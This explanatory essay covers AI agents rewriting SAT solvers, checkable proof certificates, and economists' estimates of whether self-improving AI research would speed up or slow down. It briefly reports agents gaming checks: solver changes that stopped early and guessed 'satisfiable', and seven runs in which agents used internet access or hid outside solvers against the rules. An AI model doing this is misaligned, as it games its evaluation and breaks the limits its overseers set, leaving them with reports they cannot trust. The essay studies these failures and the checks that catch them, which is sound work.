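*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system developed mainly at NVIDIA that gave AI agents unusual freedom to rewrite SAT solvers. It started with the code of five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition: the winner Kissat, three other solvers with Kissat in their names, and AMSAT. One Claude model planned each change and another wrote the code. The agents could edit any file in the solver, which meant tens of thousands of lines of C and C++. They were not allowed to write code for particular problems, or to bundle several solvers into one program and run them side by side.

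Each new version had to pass two checks before its speed counted. First, it had to compile and get through 115 trivial formulas without crashing. Second, it ran on a larger set of past competition problems, where a script tested every satisfying assignment and an external checker tested every proof of unsatisfiability. A version that passed both checks attempted all 400 problems from the 2024 competition on a cluster of 800 nodes, which took about an hour. If it beat the current champion, it replaced it. The agents went through 70 of these cycles.

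Over the whole run, 11 versions crashed on some problems, four gave wrong answers or invalid proofs, and nine were much slower. In an earlier trial without written rules about correctness, seven of 20 cycles failed outright and eight made the solver much worse. Some changes in that trial made the solver stop early and guess that a formula was satisfiable, which would have looked like progress if nobody had checked the answers.

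Yu's team then tested the best versions on the 2025 competition's problems, which the agents had never used:

| Solver | Solved in the official competition (of 400) | Solved in Yu's rerun (of 400) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best three SATLUTION versions | did not enter | 347, 345, 344 |
| AE-Kissat-MAB (winner) | 327 | 334 |
| Kissat (runner-up) | 321 | 331 |

The rerun used different machines, so solvers can be compared fairly only within its column. SATLUTION's best version solved 13 more problems than the winner and 16 more (about 5%) than Kissat, the strongest human-written entry. This is much better evidence than its lead on the 2024 problems, because those problems had guided all 70 cycles. Codel and colleagues report that 300 of the 400 problems from 2025 had never appeared in a competition. However, if Yu's team picked the three versions by their 2025 results, some of the lead is luck.

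The choice of score also affected what the agents improved. While they mainly saw how many problems each version solved, the solver gained most on unsatisfiable formulas. After 33 cycles the team added PAR-2, a score that also counts solving time, and the agents turned to satisfiable formulas. The team had withheld PAR-2 because they feared the agents would raise the score without improving the solver.

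It isn't clear which changes produced the gain. The code grew by more than 10,000 lines, and Yu's team say its parts are too entangled for a controlled ablation. The agents made quick progress in the first five to ten cycles, partly by combining strengths of the five original solvers. Later they added features such as a more compact layout for the watch lists and a learning rule that adjusts the amount of vivification.

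In the system that Yu's team call "self-evolving", Claude models wrote each new version of the solver. The solver took no part in this, and making it faster did not make the models better programmers. The system did revise its own instructions, for example by adding a rule against a coding pattern that had caused a failure. People wrote the program that scored the solvers, and the proof checker came from outside the system.

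### Rewriting one function at a time

Earlier systems let the model change less of the solver. *AutoSAT* (Sun and Ye, 2024) lets it rewrite only certain heuristics, the rules of thumb that a CDCL solver uses for decisions such as when to restart. One of its selection methods has the model write a variant of the current solver, then keeps the better of the two. The resulting solvers beat MiniSat on nine of 12 datasets and Kissat on four.

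Its successor, AutoModSAT, also works on a solver with replaceable parts. Sun, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models*, report a 40% improvement over the solver they started from and 30% over leading solvers. AutoModSAT also beat leading solvers on most datasets after the team had tuned those solvers' parameters. That comparison is more informative because both sides were adapted to specific families of problems, and a solver adapted to one family should beat a general-purpose solver with default settings, whether or not a language model did the adapting. *SolSearch* (2025) has a model rewrite solver code by trial and error on a planned sequence of problems, and reports encouraging but preliminary results.

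AE-Kissat-MAB, a solver developed with a similar method, won the 2025 SAT Competition. *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the solver's developers used DeepSeek-R1 to analyse strategies, ChatGPT-4.5 to generate them and Claude 3.7 to write the code. They started from Kissat 4.0.2 and a variant that picks between branching methods as it runs. The winning solver differs from that variant mainly in one function, which chooses the branching method at restarts. Yu's team count this solver among the "human-designed" winners that SATLUTION beat, although language models had helped to improve it.

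AE-Kissat-MAB's lead over Kissat came entirely from satisfiable formulas. It solved 173 of them, compared with Kissat's 163, but 154 unsatisfiable ones, compared with Kissat's 158. Changing the branching choice apparently helped the solver find solutions sooner without shortening its proofs.

For 2026, the SAT Competition's organisers created separate categories for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers. These solvers follow the same rules as the others and can win their own awards, but not the regular prizes.

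### A new solver for each kind of problem

In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) asked agents to write solvers from scratch, each for a single family of formulas. The 189 families came from a public database of 31,809 competition problems. For each family, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol received 80% of the formulas and had up to two hours of working time and ten test runs. It saw results only for those formulas, and the other 20% served as the final test. A full run cost $37 on average.

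The prompt told agents to work out what problem the formulas came from and solve that problem directly. One family, for example, encodes the problem of placing rooks on a chessboard. Its specialist solver identifies the rooks and the board in the clauses and proves by counting that the rows cannot hold enough rooks. The specialists used known algorithms from the literature, and over half still used clause learning, usually together with other methods.

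Green's team compared each specialist with whichever of the last four competition winners did best on the family's training formulas. The specialist was faster on 121 of the 189 families. PAR-2 improved by an average factor of 12, or 5 when the time for checking answers is included on both sides. On the binary-tree-parity family, the factor was about 323,000. PAR-2 counts a failure as twice the 600-second limit, so the competition winner's average was at most 1,200 seconds and the specialist must have averaged under four milliseconds. As with the mixed-integer solvers, a different limit or penalty would give a different factor.

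The average also gives every family the same weight, whatever its size. One family, called agile, has 2,597 circuit formulas. Of the 520 held-out formulas in that family, the best of three specialists solved 341, while the general-purpose solver solved 499.

The specialist solvers did about as well on held-out formulas as on the ones they had trained on, so they had not just memorised the answers, but they were still fragile. In one family, the only formula with renamed variables and reordered clauses was held out, so the agent had never seen one like it. Its solver scored 10,000 times worse than the general-purpose one, but 14 times better when that formula was excluded.

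Agents also broke the rules. Green's team audited all 567 runs, three per family, for internet access and for outside solvers hidden in the submitted code. The team found seven violations and repeated those runs.

Gains on benchmark formulas did not always carry over to real tools. The team put specialists into five existing systems, including tools that verify C and Rust programs. On new tasks, with checking included, the specialists beat the built-in solver in only two of the five. One reason is that some tools send their solver a series of related queries and reuse earlier work, which the specialists cannot do. In one of the two systems where the specialists won, the specialist supported only eight of the 16 new tasks.

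Green's team also combined more than a hundred early specialist solvers into one general-purpose solver, which they say won "the SAT track" in 2026. They probably mean the ranking on satisfiable formulas in the category for AI-generated solvers, since the rules barred such solvers from the regular prizes.

### Checking an answer without trusting the solver

A "satisfiable" answer is easy to check, because a program can put the solver's values into the formula and see whether every clause is true. An "unsatisfiable" answer means that none of the 2ⁿ possible assignments to the formula's n variables works. No single assignment can show that, so solvers print a checkable proof. SAT competitions have required such proofs since 2013, at first only in some tracks.

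Take the clauses (x or y), (not x or y), (not y or z) and (not y or not z). A solver can prove them unsatisfiable in two lines:

1. y
2. the empty clause

Each line adds a clause to the formula. The empty clause contains no literals, so nothing can make it true, and a valid proof that ends with it shows that the formula has no solution. To test a line, the checker assumes that every literal in it is false and then propagates, just as a solver does. For line 1, it assumes that y is false. The first clause forces x to be true, and then the second clause fails. Since y cannot be false, the checker adds y to the formula. Line 2 is the empty clause, so there is nothing to assume. Because y is now true, the third clause forces z to be true and the fourth clause fails, so the proof is valid.

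If a faulty solver printed the same proof for only the first three clauses, which have a solution, line 1 would still pass. At line 2 the checker would make y and z true, find no conflict and reject the proof.

This test is called reverse unit propagation, or RUP. Every clause that a CDCL solver learns from a conflict passes it, so the solver can produce most of its proof by writing down its learned clauses in order.

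The DRAT format adds two things to RUP, one of which is deletion. A proof can contain millions of clauses, and keeping them all slows the checker, so the proof also lists clauses to drop. This is safe because dropping a clause can never make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

The other addition is the RAT rule, which accepts some clauses that don't follow from the formula. The winner of the 2023 competition needed it for bounded variable addition, which replaces six clauses such as (a or d) and (a or e) with five that contain a new variable x. One of the five, (x or d), doesn't follow from the old clauses because x appears in none of them. RAT applies to one chosen literal of the new clause, here x. The checker resolves the new clause with every existing clause that contains the opposite literal, and each result must pass RUP. No clause contains "not x" yet, so (x or d) and (x or e) pass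 with nothing to check. Resolving the next clause, (not x or a), with those two gives (a or d) and (a or e), which are already in the formula, so it passes too. After adding the other two clauses, the proof can delete the six old ones.

The rule is safe because making the chosen literal true repairs any solution that violates the new clause. This change can only break clauses that contain the opposite literal. Resolving the new clause with any of these gives a clause that follows from the formula, so the original solution satisfies it. Every literal in the new clause is false in that solution, so the true literal must come from the other clause, which still holds after the change.

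SAT Competition's *Output Format* lets competitors choose among three proof formats. GRAT uses DRAT proofs. DPR lets a step include a more general way to repair solutions. VeriPB lets proofs add up inequalities, which suits counting arguments. If four pigeons each need their own hole and there are only three holes, adding the four pigeon constraints shows that at least four places are taken, while adding the three hole constraints shows that at most three are. In DRAT, a solver would have to express this argument in clauses.

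In all three, checking has two stages. An ordinary program first fills in the details that the solver left out. For line 1 above, it would record that the first clause and then the second produce the conflict. A second program then uses these details to check the proof step by step. This program is formally verified. Its developers used a proof assistant (software that checks mathematical proofs) to prove that it accepts a proof only if the formula is unsatisfiable.

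Users therefore have to trust only the verified checker, the computer it runs on and the translation of their question into a formula, not the program that fills in the details or the solver, whether a person or an AI wrote it. When Green's team ran specialist solvers on families of formulas they weren't built for, the checkers rejected answers in seven combinations of solver and family. In one, the solver read long lines in pieces and lost a minus sign where two pieces met, so it solved a different formula. In the other six, the answers were correct, but the checking tools rejected them because of a bug in the first stage. Such a bug cannot make the second stage accept a false proof.

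Testing gives a weaker guarantee than certificates do. SATLUTION's checks covered a few hundred benchmark problems, and a solver that passes them can still be wrong about the next formula. *Can LLMs Build a MaxSAT Solver from Papers?* (2026) raises the related concern that an agent may write code that works on the available benchmarks instead of implementing the intended algorithm. A certificate lets a checker verify each answer, however the solver arrived at it. It doesn't guarantee that the solver will answer at all, so a solver tuned to old benchmarks can still be slow on new problems.

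### What certificates cost and where they are missing

Checking a proof takes roughly as long as solving the problem, according to Codel's team, but is much faster when the solver supplies the details itself. The 2025 competition allowed 45,000 seconds for checking, nine times the limit for solving, and counted a problem as unsolved if the checker ran out of time. On one of Green's problem families, the specialized solver was 917 times faster than the general-purpose solver excluding checking time, but about 3.6 times slower including it, because it quickly wrote proofs that took very long to check.

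Certificates can also be very large. The organisers at CRIL (2026), a French research laboratory, report that solvers wrote more than 5 terabytes of proofs at the 2026 competition for pseudo-Boolean solvers, which handle inequalities over true/false variables. In the part of the competition where solvers don't provide proofs, the organisers can only check an "unsatisfiable" answer by seeing whether another solver has found a solution, and CRIL's *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026) warns that these answers are not reliable.

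The same problem arises on a larger scale with parallel SAT solvers. The rules of the 2026 parallel track require evidence only for satisfiable formulas. SAtRes also entered a version of Mallob that checks its proofs as it runs, but this version did much worse than the winning one. Part of the gap may be because the checked version used CaDiCaL instead of Kissat. The group has developed a format that lets many processors write and check a proof together.

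SMT proofs cover less than SAT proofs because an SMT checker needs rules for arithmetic, arrays and every other theory, and for the many ways a solver rewrites a formula before the search. None of SMT-COMP's five tracks in 2026 is for proofs. In *LLM2SMT* (2026), an agent wrote an SMT solver for one theory with no human-written code, and it solved nearly as many problems as the established solvers Z3 and cvc5. Producing proofs that the proof assistant Lean would accept was the hardest part. It took a lot of human guidance and still fails on some problems.

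Chess engines have no general equivalent of a certificate. A program can confirm a forced mate by playing through every reply, and endgame tables give the exact result for positions with up to seven pieces. But when Stockfish rates one move half a pawn above another, no short record can prove that the rating is correct. Someone who let an AI rewrite an engine would have to rely on match results, which can miss serious weaknesses. The Go program KataGo's results in ordinary games did not reveal that a simple strategy could beat it.

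## Estimates of how much progress each unit of research buys

Unlike SATLUTION's agents, which did not benefit from the faster solvers they wrote, an AI system that improved its own ability to do research would find each further improvement more easily. Whether its progress would speed up or die away depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Economists have a model of this, and researchers have fitted it to the records of Stockfish and of SAT solvers.

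### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones introduced the model in 1995 to describe productivity in whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software. Let A be a program's efficiency, which doubles when the program needs half as much computing for the same result, and let I be the research input, such as the number of researchers. Efficiency then grows at the rate

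$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta \, I^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The constant θ sets the overall pace of progress. The exponent λ describes how that pace depends on research effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, the gain is smaller because they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder progress gets as the program improves. If β is 1, a program that is twice as efficient improves half as fast for the same effort.

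The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research. When research input and efficiency both grow steadily, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input.

If a program does the research on itself using a fixed set of computers, doubling its efficiency doubles the research input. I is then proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). As the program improves, growth speeds up if r is above 1, meaning λ is larger than β, and slows down if r is below 1.

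For example, suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. If r is 2, then β is 0.5. The improved program supplies twice as much research, but improvements are 2^0.5 = 1.41 times harder to find, so growth is 2/1.41 = 1.41 times faster and the second doubling takes 8.5 months. If r is two-thirds, then β is 1.5. Improvements become 2.83 times harder to find, so the second doubling takes 17 months.

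| Doubling | Months if r = 2 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 2/3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 8.5 | 12 | 17 |
| 3rd | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 4th | 4.2 | 12 | 34 |
| 5th | 3 | 12 | 48 |
| All five | 34 | 60 | 135 |

With r = 2, infinitely many doublings would take only 41 months in total. No real program can become infinitely efficient, so the formula must stop holding before then. With r = 2/3, growth never stops but keeps slowing.

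The threshold of 1 applies only if the hardware stays the same. Erdil and colleagues also model an economy that reinvests its output in more capital, where output is A × K^α and K is the amount of capital. Growth in that model runs away when r + α is above 1, so if α is one-third, an r of 0.7 is enough.

### The estimate from Stockfish

Stockfish has the best data, because its developers have measured its progress and logged their tests for more than a decade. Erdil's team used 255 Elo measurements of successive versions, starting in 2013, and converted them into efficiency gains. They measured research input as the number of tests Fishtest completed per day, averaged over 30 days.

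The best fit has λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, so r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Doubling the number of tests would make progress about 31% faster, and doubling the engine's efficiency would slow further progress by about 28%. Because r is only slightly below 1, an engine with these exponents that did its own research could still improve a great deal, with each doubling taking 6% longer than the one before. If the first doubling took 12 months, the eleventh would take about 21 months, and the engine would be about 1,000 times as efficient after ten doublings as at the start.

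*Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, an essay from Epoch AI, where Erdil's team worked, treats the Stockfish result as weak evidence against runaway growth. The evidence is weak because the estimate is only a little more than one standard error below 1, the threshold for runaway growth, and because AI research may not resemble chess programming.

A simpler method is to divide the annual growth in Stockfish's efficiency, 55%, by the annual growth in the number of tests, 23%. This gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value of 0.83. The method works when growth has settled into a steady pace, but according to the fitted model, Stockfish's growth hasn't. With r at 0.83, tests growing at 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year, so the model predicts a marked slowdown.

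Erdil's team found some evidence that testing affects progress. A statistical test rejected λ = 0 (p = 0.004), and the full model predicted the last fifth of the data slightly better than a model in which research input has no effect. But contributors may submit more tests when improvements look easy to find, and the team could not correct for this.

The number of tests is also a crude measure of research. A test that stops after 5,000 games counts as much as one that takes 90,000. More importantly, some of the research happened outside Fishtest. The largest jump in the data came in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a neural network evaluation that Yu Nasu had developed for shogi. The Leela project later supplied training data. Fishtest's logs include the tests that fitted these ideas into Stockfish, but not the work behind them.

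### What an Elo point is worth in computing time

Erdil's team converted a lead of ΔE Elo points into an efficiency factor of exp(ΔE/143), on the advice of a major Stockfish contributor. Each doubling of speed is then worth 99 Elo, which is consistent with the finding by Stockfish's developers that running 1% faster gains about 1.4 Elo in their longer test games.

The estimate of 0.83 for r assumes 99 Elo per doubling, but longer thinking time gained only 73 Elo per doubling in the developers' tests. If a doubling is worth fewer points, the same rise in Elo contains more doublings of efficiency, and r rises in proportion. At 73 Elo per doubling, r would be 0.83 × 99/73, or about 1.1. It exceeds 1 if a doubling is worth less than 82 Elo, and chess programmers often quote 70.

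Hippke's time-handicap matches suggest a lower r. Stockfish 13 is 631 Elo ahead of Stockfish 3 in the developers' tests, which the formula converts to 82 times as much computing, but Hippke found that Stockfish 3 needed only 32 times as much to catch up. If the formula overstated progress by the same proportion throughout, r would be about 0.65. Hippke's games were very fast, though, and extra time helps more in fast games. Vondele's estimate of a 400-fold improvement over 11 years implies almost exactly the growth rate that Erdil's team used.

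Depending on the conversion, r could be anywhere from about 0.65 to 1.1 before allowing for statistical error. The standard error of 0.15 covers measurement noise but not the choice of conversion. Using a single conversion is also a simplification, because the value of doubling an engine's time depends on how much time it already has.

### SAT solvers and other fields

For other fields, Erdil's team had only an average rate of progress over many years. They began with a very broad prior distribution for r, with a median of 1 and 90% of the probability between 0.03 and 37.5, and updated it on that average. They measured research input as the number of different authors who had published on the subject, according to OpenAlex, a database of academic papers.

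| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Period | Median r | 90% interval | Simple ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 1997–2018 | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 | 4.2 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 | 1.5 |
| Computer vision | 9 months | 2012–2022 | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 2015–2019 | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 | 1.7 |

All four medians are above 1. Epoch AI says none is significantly above 1, but the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above it. The figures for computer vision and reinforcement learning measure how efficiently systems train and learn, not how efficiently they run, so the threshold of 1 doesn't strictly apply. For comparison, the economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors estimated r at about 0.32 for the whole US economy, and Erdil's team got 0.25 from the same data.

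The SAT estimate has the highest median and the weakest basis. Erdil's team inferred, rather than measured, a doubling every two years. They combined Moore's law, under which hardware efficiency doubles every two years, with the claim in the time-leap experiment's abstract that algorithms had at least as much impact as hardware. Over 21 years, that rate amounts to a factor of about 1,400. But Fichte's team, which ran the experiment, counted solved problems rather than measuring a speed-up, and their revised totals support the abstract's claim less well.

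Faster processors gave programs that run on one core a smaller gain. Koch's team measured a twentyfold speed-up over two decades, or roughly a doubling every 4.6 years. If SAT software had improved only at that rate, the simple ratio would fall from 4.2 to 1.8.

The fits also don't show whether the model suits these fields, since one data point isn't enough to test it. The median λ for SAT solvers is 2.1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress more than four times as fast. Other economists have found instead that each extra researcher adds less than the one before.

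The estimate depends as much on who counts as a contributor as on how fast the solvers improved. The simple ratio implies that the number of SAT authors grew by about 8% a year. This count gives a theorist who publishes on random formulas the same weight as Armin Biere, whose code many recent competition winners share. If the true research input grew twice as fast as the number of authors, the simple ratio would be half as large. Erdil's team point out that in a young field, a narrow count, such as people working on the leading chess engines, often grows much faster than a broad one, such as everyone working on game-playing programs, because it starts from a smaller number. The narrow count then gives a lower r.

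### Grace's survey of six fields

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace tried to compare software and hardware progress in SAT solvers, chess and Go, factoring, physics simulations, optimisation and machine learning. She found that gains from better algorithms were typically 50–100% as large as gains from hardware. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo a year for four decades, and Go programs about one handicap stone a year for three decades. Hardware was responsible for very roughly half of the gains in both games.

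For SAT, she used the competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011 and compared the fastest time on each problem that appeared in two consecutive competitions. The 189 industrial and handcrafted problems took on average 35% less time after two years, or 19% less per year. Progress varied greatly with difficulty:

| Best time in the earlier competition | Problems | Reduction in time per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
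| Under 1 second | 20 | 9% |
| 1 to 100 seconds | 59 | 14% |
| Over 100 seconds | 110 | 24% |

The averages leave out problems that solvers could solve only in the later year, so they miss some of the progress. They also include a hardware change in 2011. Grace concludes that the overall gain is around 10% a year, lower than the 19% in her table.

With the number of authors that Erdil's team used, a 19% yearly reduction gives a simple ratio of 2.5 and a 10% reduction gives 1.3. Grace's data cover only four years, so they can't replace the longer record. Still, with the same model and count of researchers, the simple ratio for SAT can be 4.2, 2.5, 1.8 or 1.3.

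Grace warned that people notice a problem when progress on it is fast, so problems chosen afterwards exaggerate progress. In her example from João Marques-Silva's collection of solving times, the formula bf1355-638 took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, while c6288 was still unsolved after 3,000 seconds in every year listed. A more extreme example comes from optimisation, where one production-planning problem became 43 million times faster to solve in 15 years. A White House advisory report credited better algorithms with a factor of 43,000 in that speedup. The algorithmic gain is about one doubling a year, whereas the factor of 50 that Koch's team found for mixed-integer programming over 20 years is one doubling every three and a half years.

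She collected mostly outputs because inputs are harder to measure. Even when one person writes a chess program, it is unclear how many hours they spend on it and how many of the ideas come from other programmers. Erdil's team later had to choose a stand-in for these quantities.

### Does better hardware produce better algorithms?

The economist Robin Hanson saw a draft of Grace's findings and thought the similar rates of progress in hardware and algorithms needed an explanation, since large companies design chips while many small teams write algorithms. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he suggested that researchers always have plenty of decent ideas but can't explore most of them until computers are fast enough. He also suggested that they may already know better algorithms whose overheads make them too slow on small machines.

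From this, Hanson predicted that algorithms that run on one core would improve more slowly than before, because single cores were no longer getting much faster while computers with many cores were still improving. That hasn't clearly happened. Stockfish kept doubling its efficiency in less than two years, although developers test it mostly on one core, and single-core SAT solvers also kept improving in the Museum's reruns.

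A weaker form of the explanation fits better. More cores let developers run more test games at once, even if each game uses only one core, so Fishtest's volunteers could supply more and more testing. Some newer software, such as Stockfish's neural network and Knuth's clause-learning solver, also needs newer hardware to reach its full strength.

If Hanson is right, the estimates of r are too high, because they are calculated as if researchers or tests produced all progress in software, including any part that came from better computers. Hanson concluded that self-improving algorithms are less likely to make huge gains.

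### Yudkowsky's reading of computer chess

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) drew nearly the opposite conclusion from chess. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows only if each neutron leads, on average, to more than one new neutron. In the first man-made chain reaction the average was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. The equivalent threshold for research is r = 1.

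He also set out the pessimistic argument. The number of possibilities in most search problems grows exponentially, so a program may need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance. Chess ratings are a popular example. CITP, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, uses them on its blog to illustrate sharply diminishing returns to computing power. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so an engine that gains the same number of points every year may be doubling its efficiency at regular intervals. Grace notes more generally that progress that slows on one scale always speeds up on some other scale. For predicting self-improvement, she recommends measuring outputs on the same scale as inputs.

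Yudkowsky wrote that it is usually better to have modern algorithms on a ten-year-old computer than ten-year-old algorithms on a modern one, and that this is "definitely true in computer chess". He added that chess programmers put in far less effort than Intel puts into better chips. The handicap matches support his first claim for chess, since Stockfish's software improved more than processors did over the same eight years. For SAT solvers, the experiment that ran new solvers on old computers and old solvers on new ones ended close to a tie.

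However, fast progress from little effort doesn't show that r is high. A few programmers can improve a program quickly while easy improvements remain, but r measures how fast those improvements run out. In the model, a small field with many easy improvements left has a high θ, and θ doesn't affect whether growth speeds up or slows down.

Yudkowsky's stronger argument, about λ, was that human research scales very badly with the number of people, for reasons that need not apply to AI. His example was a 1999 internet chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. The players could share their analysis only by talking about it, while copies of a program could pass on their skills directly. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's forum during the game, and conceded that this substantially weakened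 the example.

If copies of an AI cooperated perfectly, λ would be closer to 1, and with Stockfish's β unchanged, r would be 2.1 instead of 0.83. But a low λ for Stockfish may have little to do with communication. If contributors try their most promising ideas first, doubling the number of tests adds mostly weaker ideas, and copies of an AI would face the same problem.

### Experiments need computing power

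The runaway scenario assumes that a more efficient AI supplies proportionally more of everything research needs. Epoch AI warns that research needs experiments, and that better software may not greatly reduce the resources they require.

Even an AI that wrote code instantly would have to wait for test results, and testing can take a lot of computing time. The simple code removal in the Stockfish developers' guide needed 91,232 of the longer test games. Those games would take about 200 days on one processor core if both players used their full minute and the extra time for 60 moves each. A stronger engine doesn't shorten the games, because the clock sets their length. A faster SAT solver finishes its tests sooner, but developers then move on to harder formulas.

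The effect on r can be large. Suppose research input is K^(2/3) × L^(1/3), where K is computing for experiments and L is researchers' work. If K is fixed, doubling L raises research input by only 26%, and the effective r is a third of the original. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a weight of about two-thirds for computing and finds that returns in AI research fall below 1. The same weight would lower the median estimate from 3.5 to 1.2 for SAT solvers and from 0.83 to 0.28 for Stockfish. However, the weight comes from AI research, and nobody seems to have estimated it for solvers or engines.

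The main later estimates come from Forethought, a research group. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) compares the feedback from better AI researchers with the growing difficulty of improving AI software. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, after adjusting for limited computing and for AI becoming smarter over time. It gives a probability of about 60% that progress would speed up at first once AI has automated the research.

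These estimates are for AI software, and they aren't independent of the earlier work because both papers draw heavily on Epoch AI's estimates, as the second Forethought paper acknowledges. Neither paper adds new measurements of solvers or engines. Erdil's team retrieved its Stockfish data in July 2023, before versions 17 to 19 were released, so fitting the model to newer data could show whether progress has slowed as the model predicts.

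The forum post proposes experiments to measure how much progress depends on computing, such as giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets. Such an experiment would be cheap to run in SAT solving. SATLUTION's agents had 800 computers to test each new solver on, and a team could run the same agents with 80 and compare how many held-out problems the resulting solvers solve.

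## What theory says about the limits of better search

Estimates of r describe how quickly improvements have become harder to find, but not how many are left. For SAT solvers, theorists have approached the second question by studying proof length. A solver that answers "unsatisfiable" produces a proof that the formula has no solution, so it can't finish in fewer steps than the shortest proof of that kind.

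### Proof length

A backtracking search that finds no solution is a resolution proof, read from the dead ends upwards. Suppose the solver sets x to true and reaches a dead end where the clause (not x or a) is false, then sets x to false and reaches a dead end where (x or a) is false. Resolving the two clauses gives the clause a, which the solver's earlier choices make false. Repeating this at every earlier choice ends in the empty clause. If every proof of this kind is long, the search is long too, however well the solver picks its variables.

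Such a proof is tree-like, meaning it uses each derived clause only once. A clause-learning solver keeps the clauses it derives and can reuse them, as general resolution allows. Reuse saves steps, for example, on a formula about a pyramid of facts, with 20 in the bottom row, 19 in the next, and so on up to one at the top. The formula makes every bottom fact true, makes each higher fact follow from the two below it, and makes the top fact false. Each fact has the form "at least one of these two variables is true", so deriving a fact from the two below it takes six resolution steps.

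A proof that keeps its results derives each of the 190 higher facts once, in 1,140 steps, and needs two more steps to reach a contradiction at the top. A tree-like proof that works upwards in the same way must derive a fact again each time it uses it. The number of copies at least doubles with each row down, so the proof uses the bottom facts more than 500,000 times. A cleverer tree-like proof could avoid some of this repetition, but Eli Ben-Sasson, Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson proved that for suitable arrangements of n facts, tree-like resolution still needs a number of steps exponential in n/log n, while general resolution needs a number proportional to n.

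Both kinds of proof use the same inference rule, so the whole saving comes from reusing clauses already derived. In 2011 Knot Pipatsrisawat and Adnan Darwiche proved that a clause-learning solver with restarts can come within a polynomial factor of the shortest resolution proof if it always makes the right choices. This helps explain why Knuth's backtracking solver gained nothing from a much faster computer while his clause-learning solver more than tripled its count.

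In 1985 Armin Haken proved that the shortest resolution proofs for pigeonhole formulas, which state that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes, one to a hole, grow exponentially with the number of holes. The formula for 21 pigeons and 20 holes has 420 variables and 4,221 clauses, which is small by industrial standards. No branching rule, restart policy or faster memory layout can get around Haken's bound, because it holds even for a solver that makes perfect choices.

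Defining new variables does get round it, as Stephen Cook showed in 1976. Start with n + 1 pigeons and n holes, and let p_ij mean that pigeon i sits in hole j. Remove the last pigeon and the last hole. If some other pigeon was in the last hole, move it to the hole that the removed pigeon has just left. The new variable q_ij records where each pigeon is after the move:

$$q_{ij} \leftrightarrow p_{ij} \lor (p_{i,n} \land p_{n+1,j})$$

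The new variables describe n pigeons in n − 1 holes and obey the same constraints as the old ones. Repeating the step eventually leaves two pigeons in one hole, which is an immediate contradiction. The proof's size grows only as about n⁴. Extended resolution is resolution that also allows such definitions.

| Proof system | Solver technique | Pyramid-type formulas | Pigeonhole formulas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
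| Tree-like resolution | Backtracking | exponential | exponential |
| General resolution | Clause learning | short | exponential |
| Extended resolution | Adding defined variables | short | short |

All three systems can refute every unsatisfiable formula, so they prove the same theorems. They differ only in how long the proofs are, and even the weakest never needs many more than 2ⁿ steps for a formula with n variables. Better inference steps can therefore shorten a propositional proof by up to an exponential factor.

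No one has found a family of formulas that provably needs very long proofs in extended resolution, so a solver that introduces the right definitions might be able to find a short proof for every unsatisfiable formula. But there are far too many possible definitions to try them all. Bounded variable addition, which the 2023 SAT Competition winner used, looks only for definitions that make the formula smaller.

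Finding short proofs is hard even without new variables. In 2019 Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a resolution proof close to the shortest one. In 2020 Marc Vinyals constructed formulas that have short resolution proofs but take exponential time for solvers with several common branching rules, including some versions of VSIDS. Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche's theorem assumes that the solver makes the right choices, but finding those choices can be the hardest part. A better branching rule can therefore still bring exponential gains on some formulas.

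### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Limits on proof length apply to particular kinds of solver, but theorists also study the worst case over every possible algorithm. They usually do this for 3-SAT, in which each clause has at most three literals. Trying every assignment of n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. In August 2026, the best guaranteed time for general 3-SAT was about 1.307ⁿ steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, which credits this bound to Dominik Scheder and a refinement by Jiang and Cai. For 100 variables, that is roughly 4 × 10¹¹ steps instead of 10³⁰.

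In 1999 Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that such improvements have a limit. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas with n variables. If it is true, researchers could keep lowering the base 1.307, but never below some fixed number greater than 1.

AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog he shares with Bill Gasarch, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm for n variables and m clauses as

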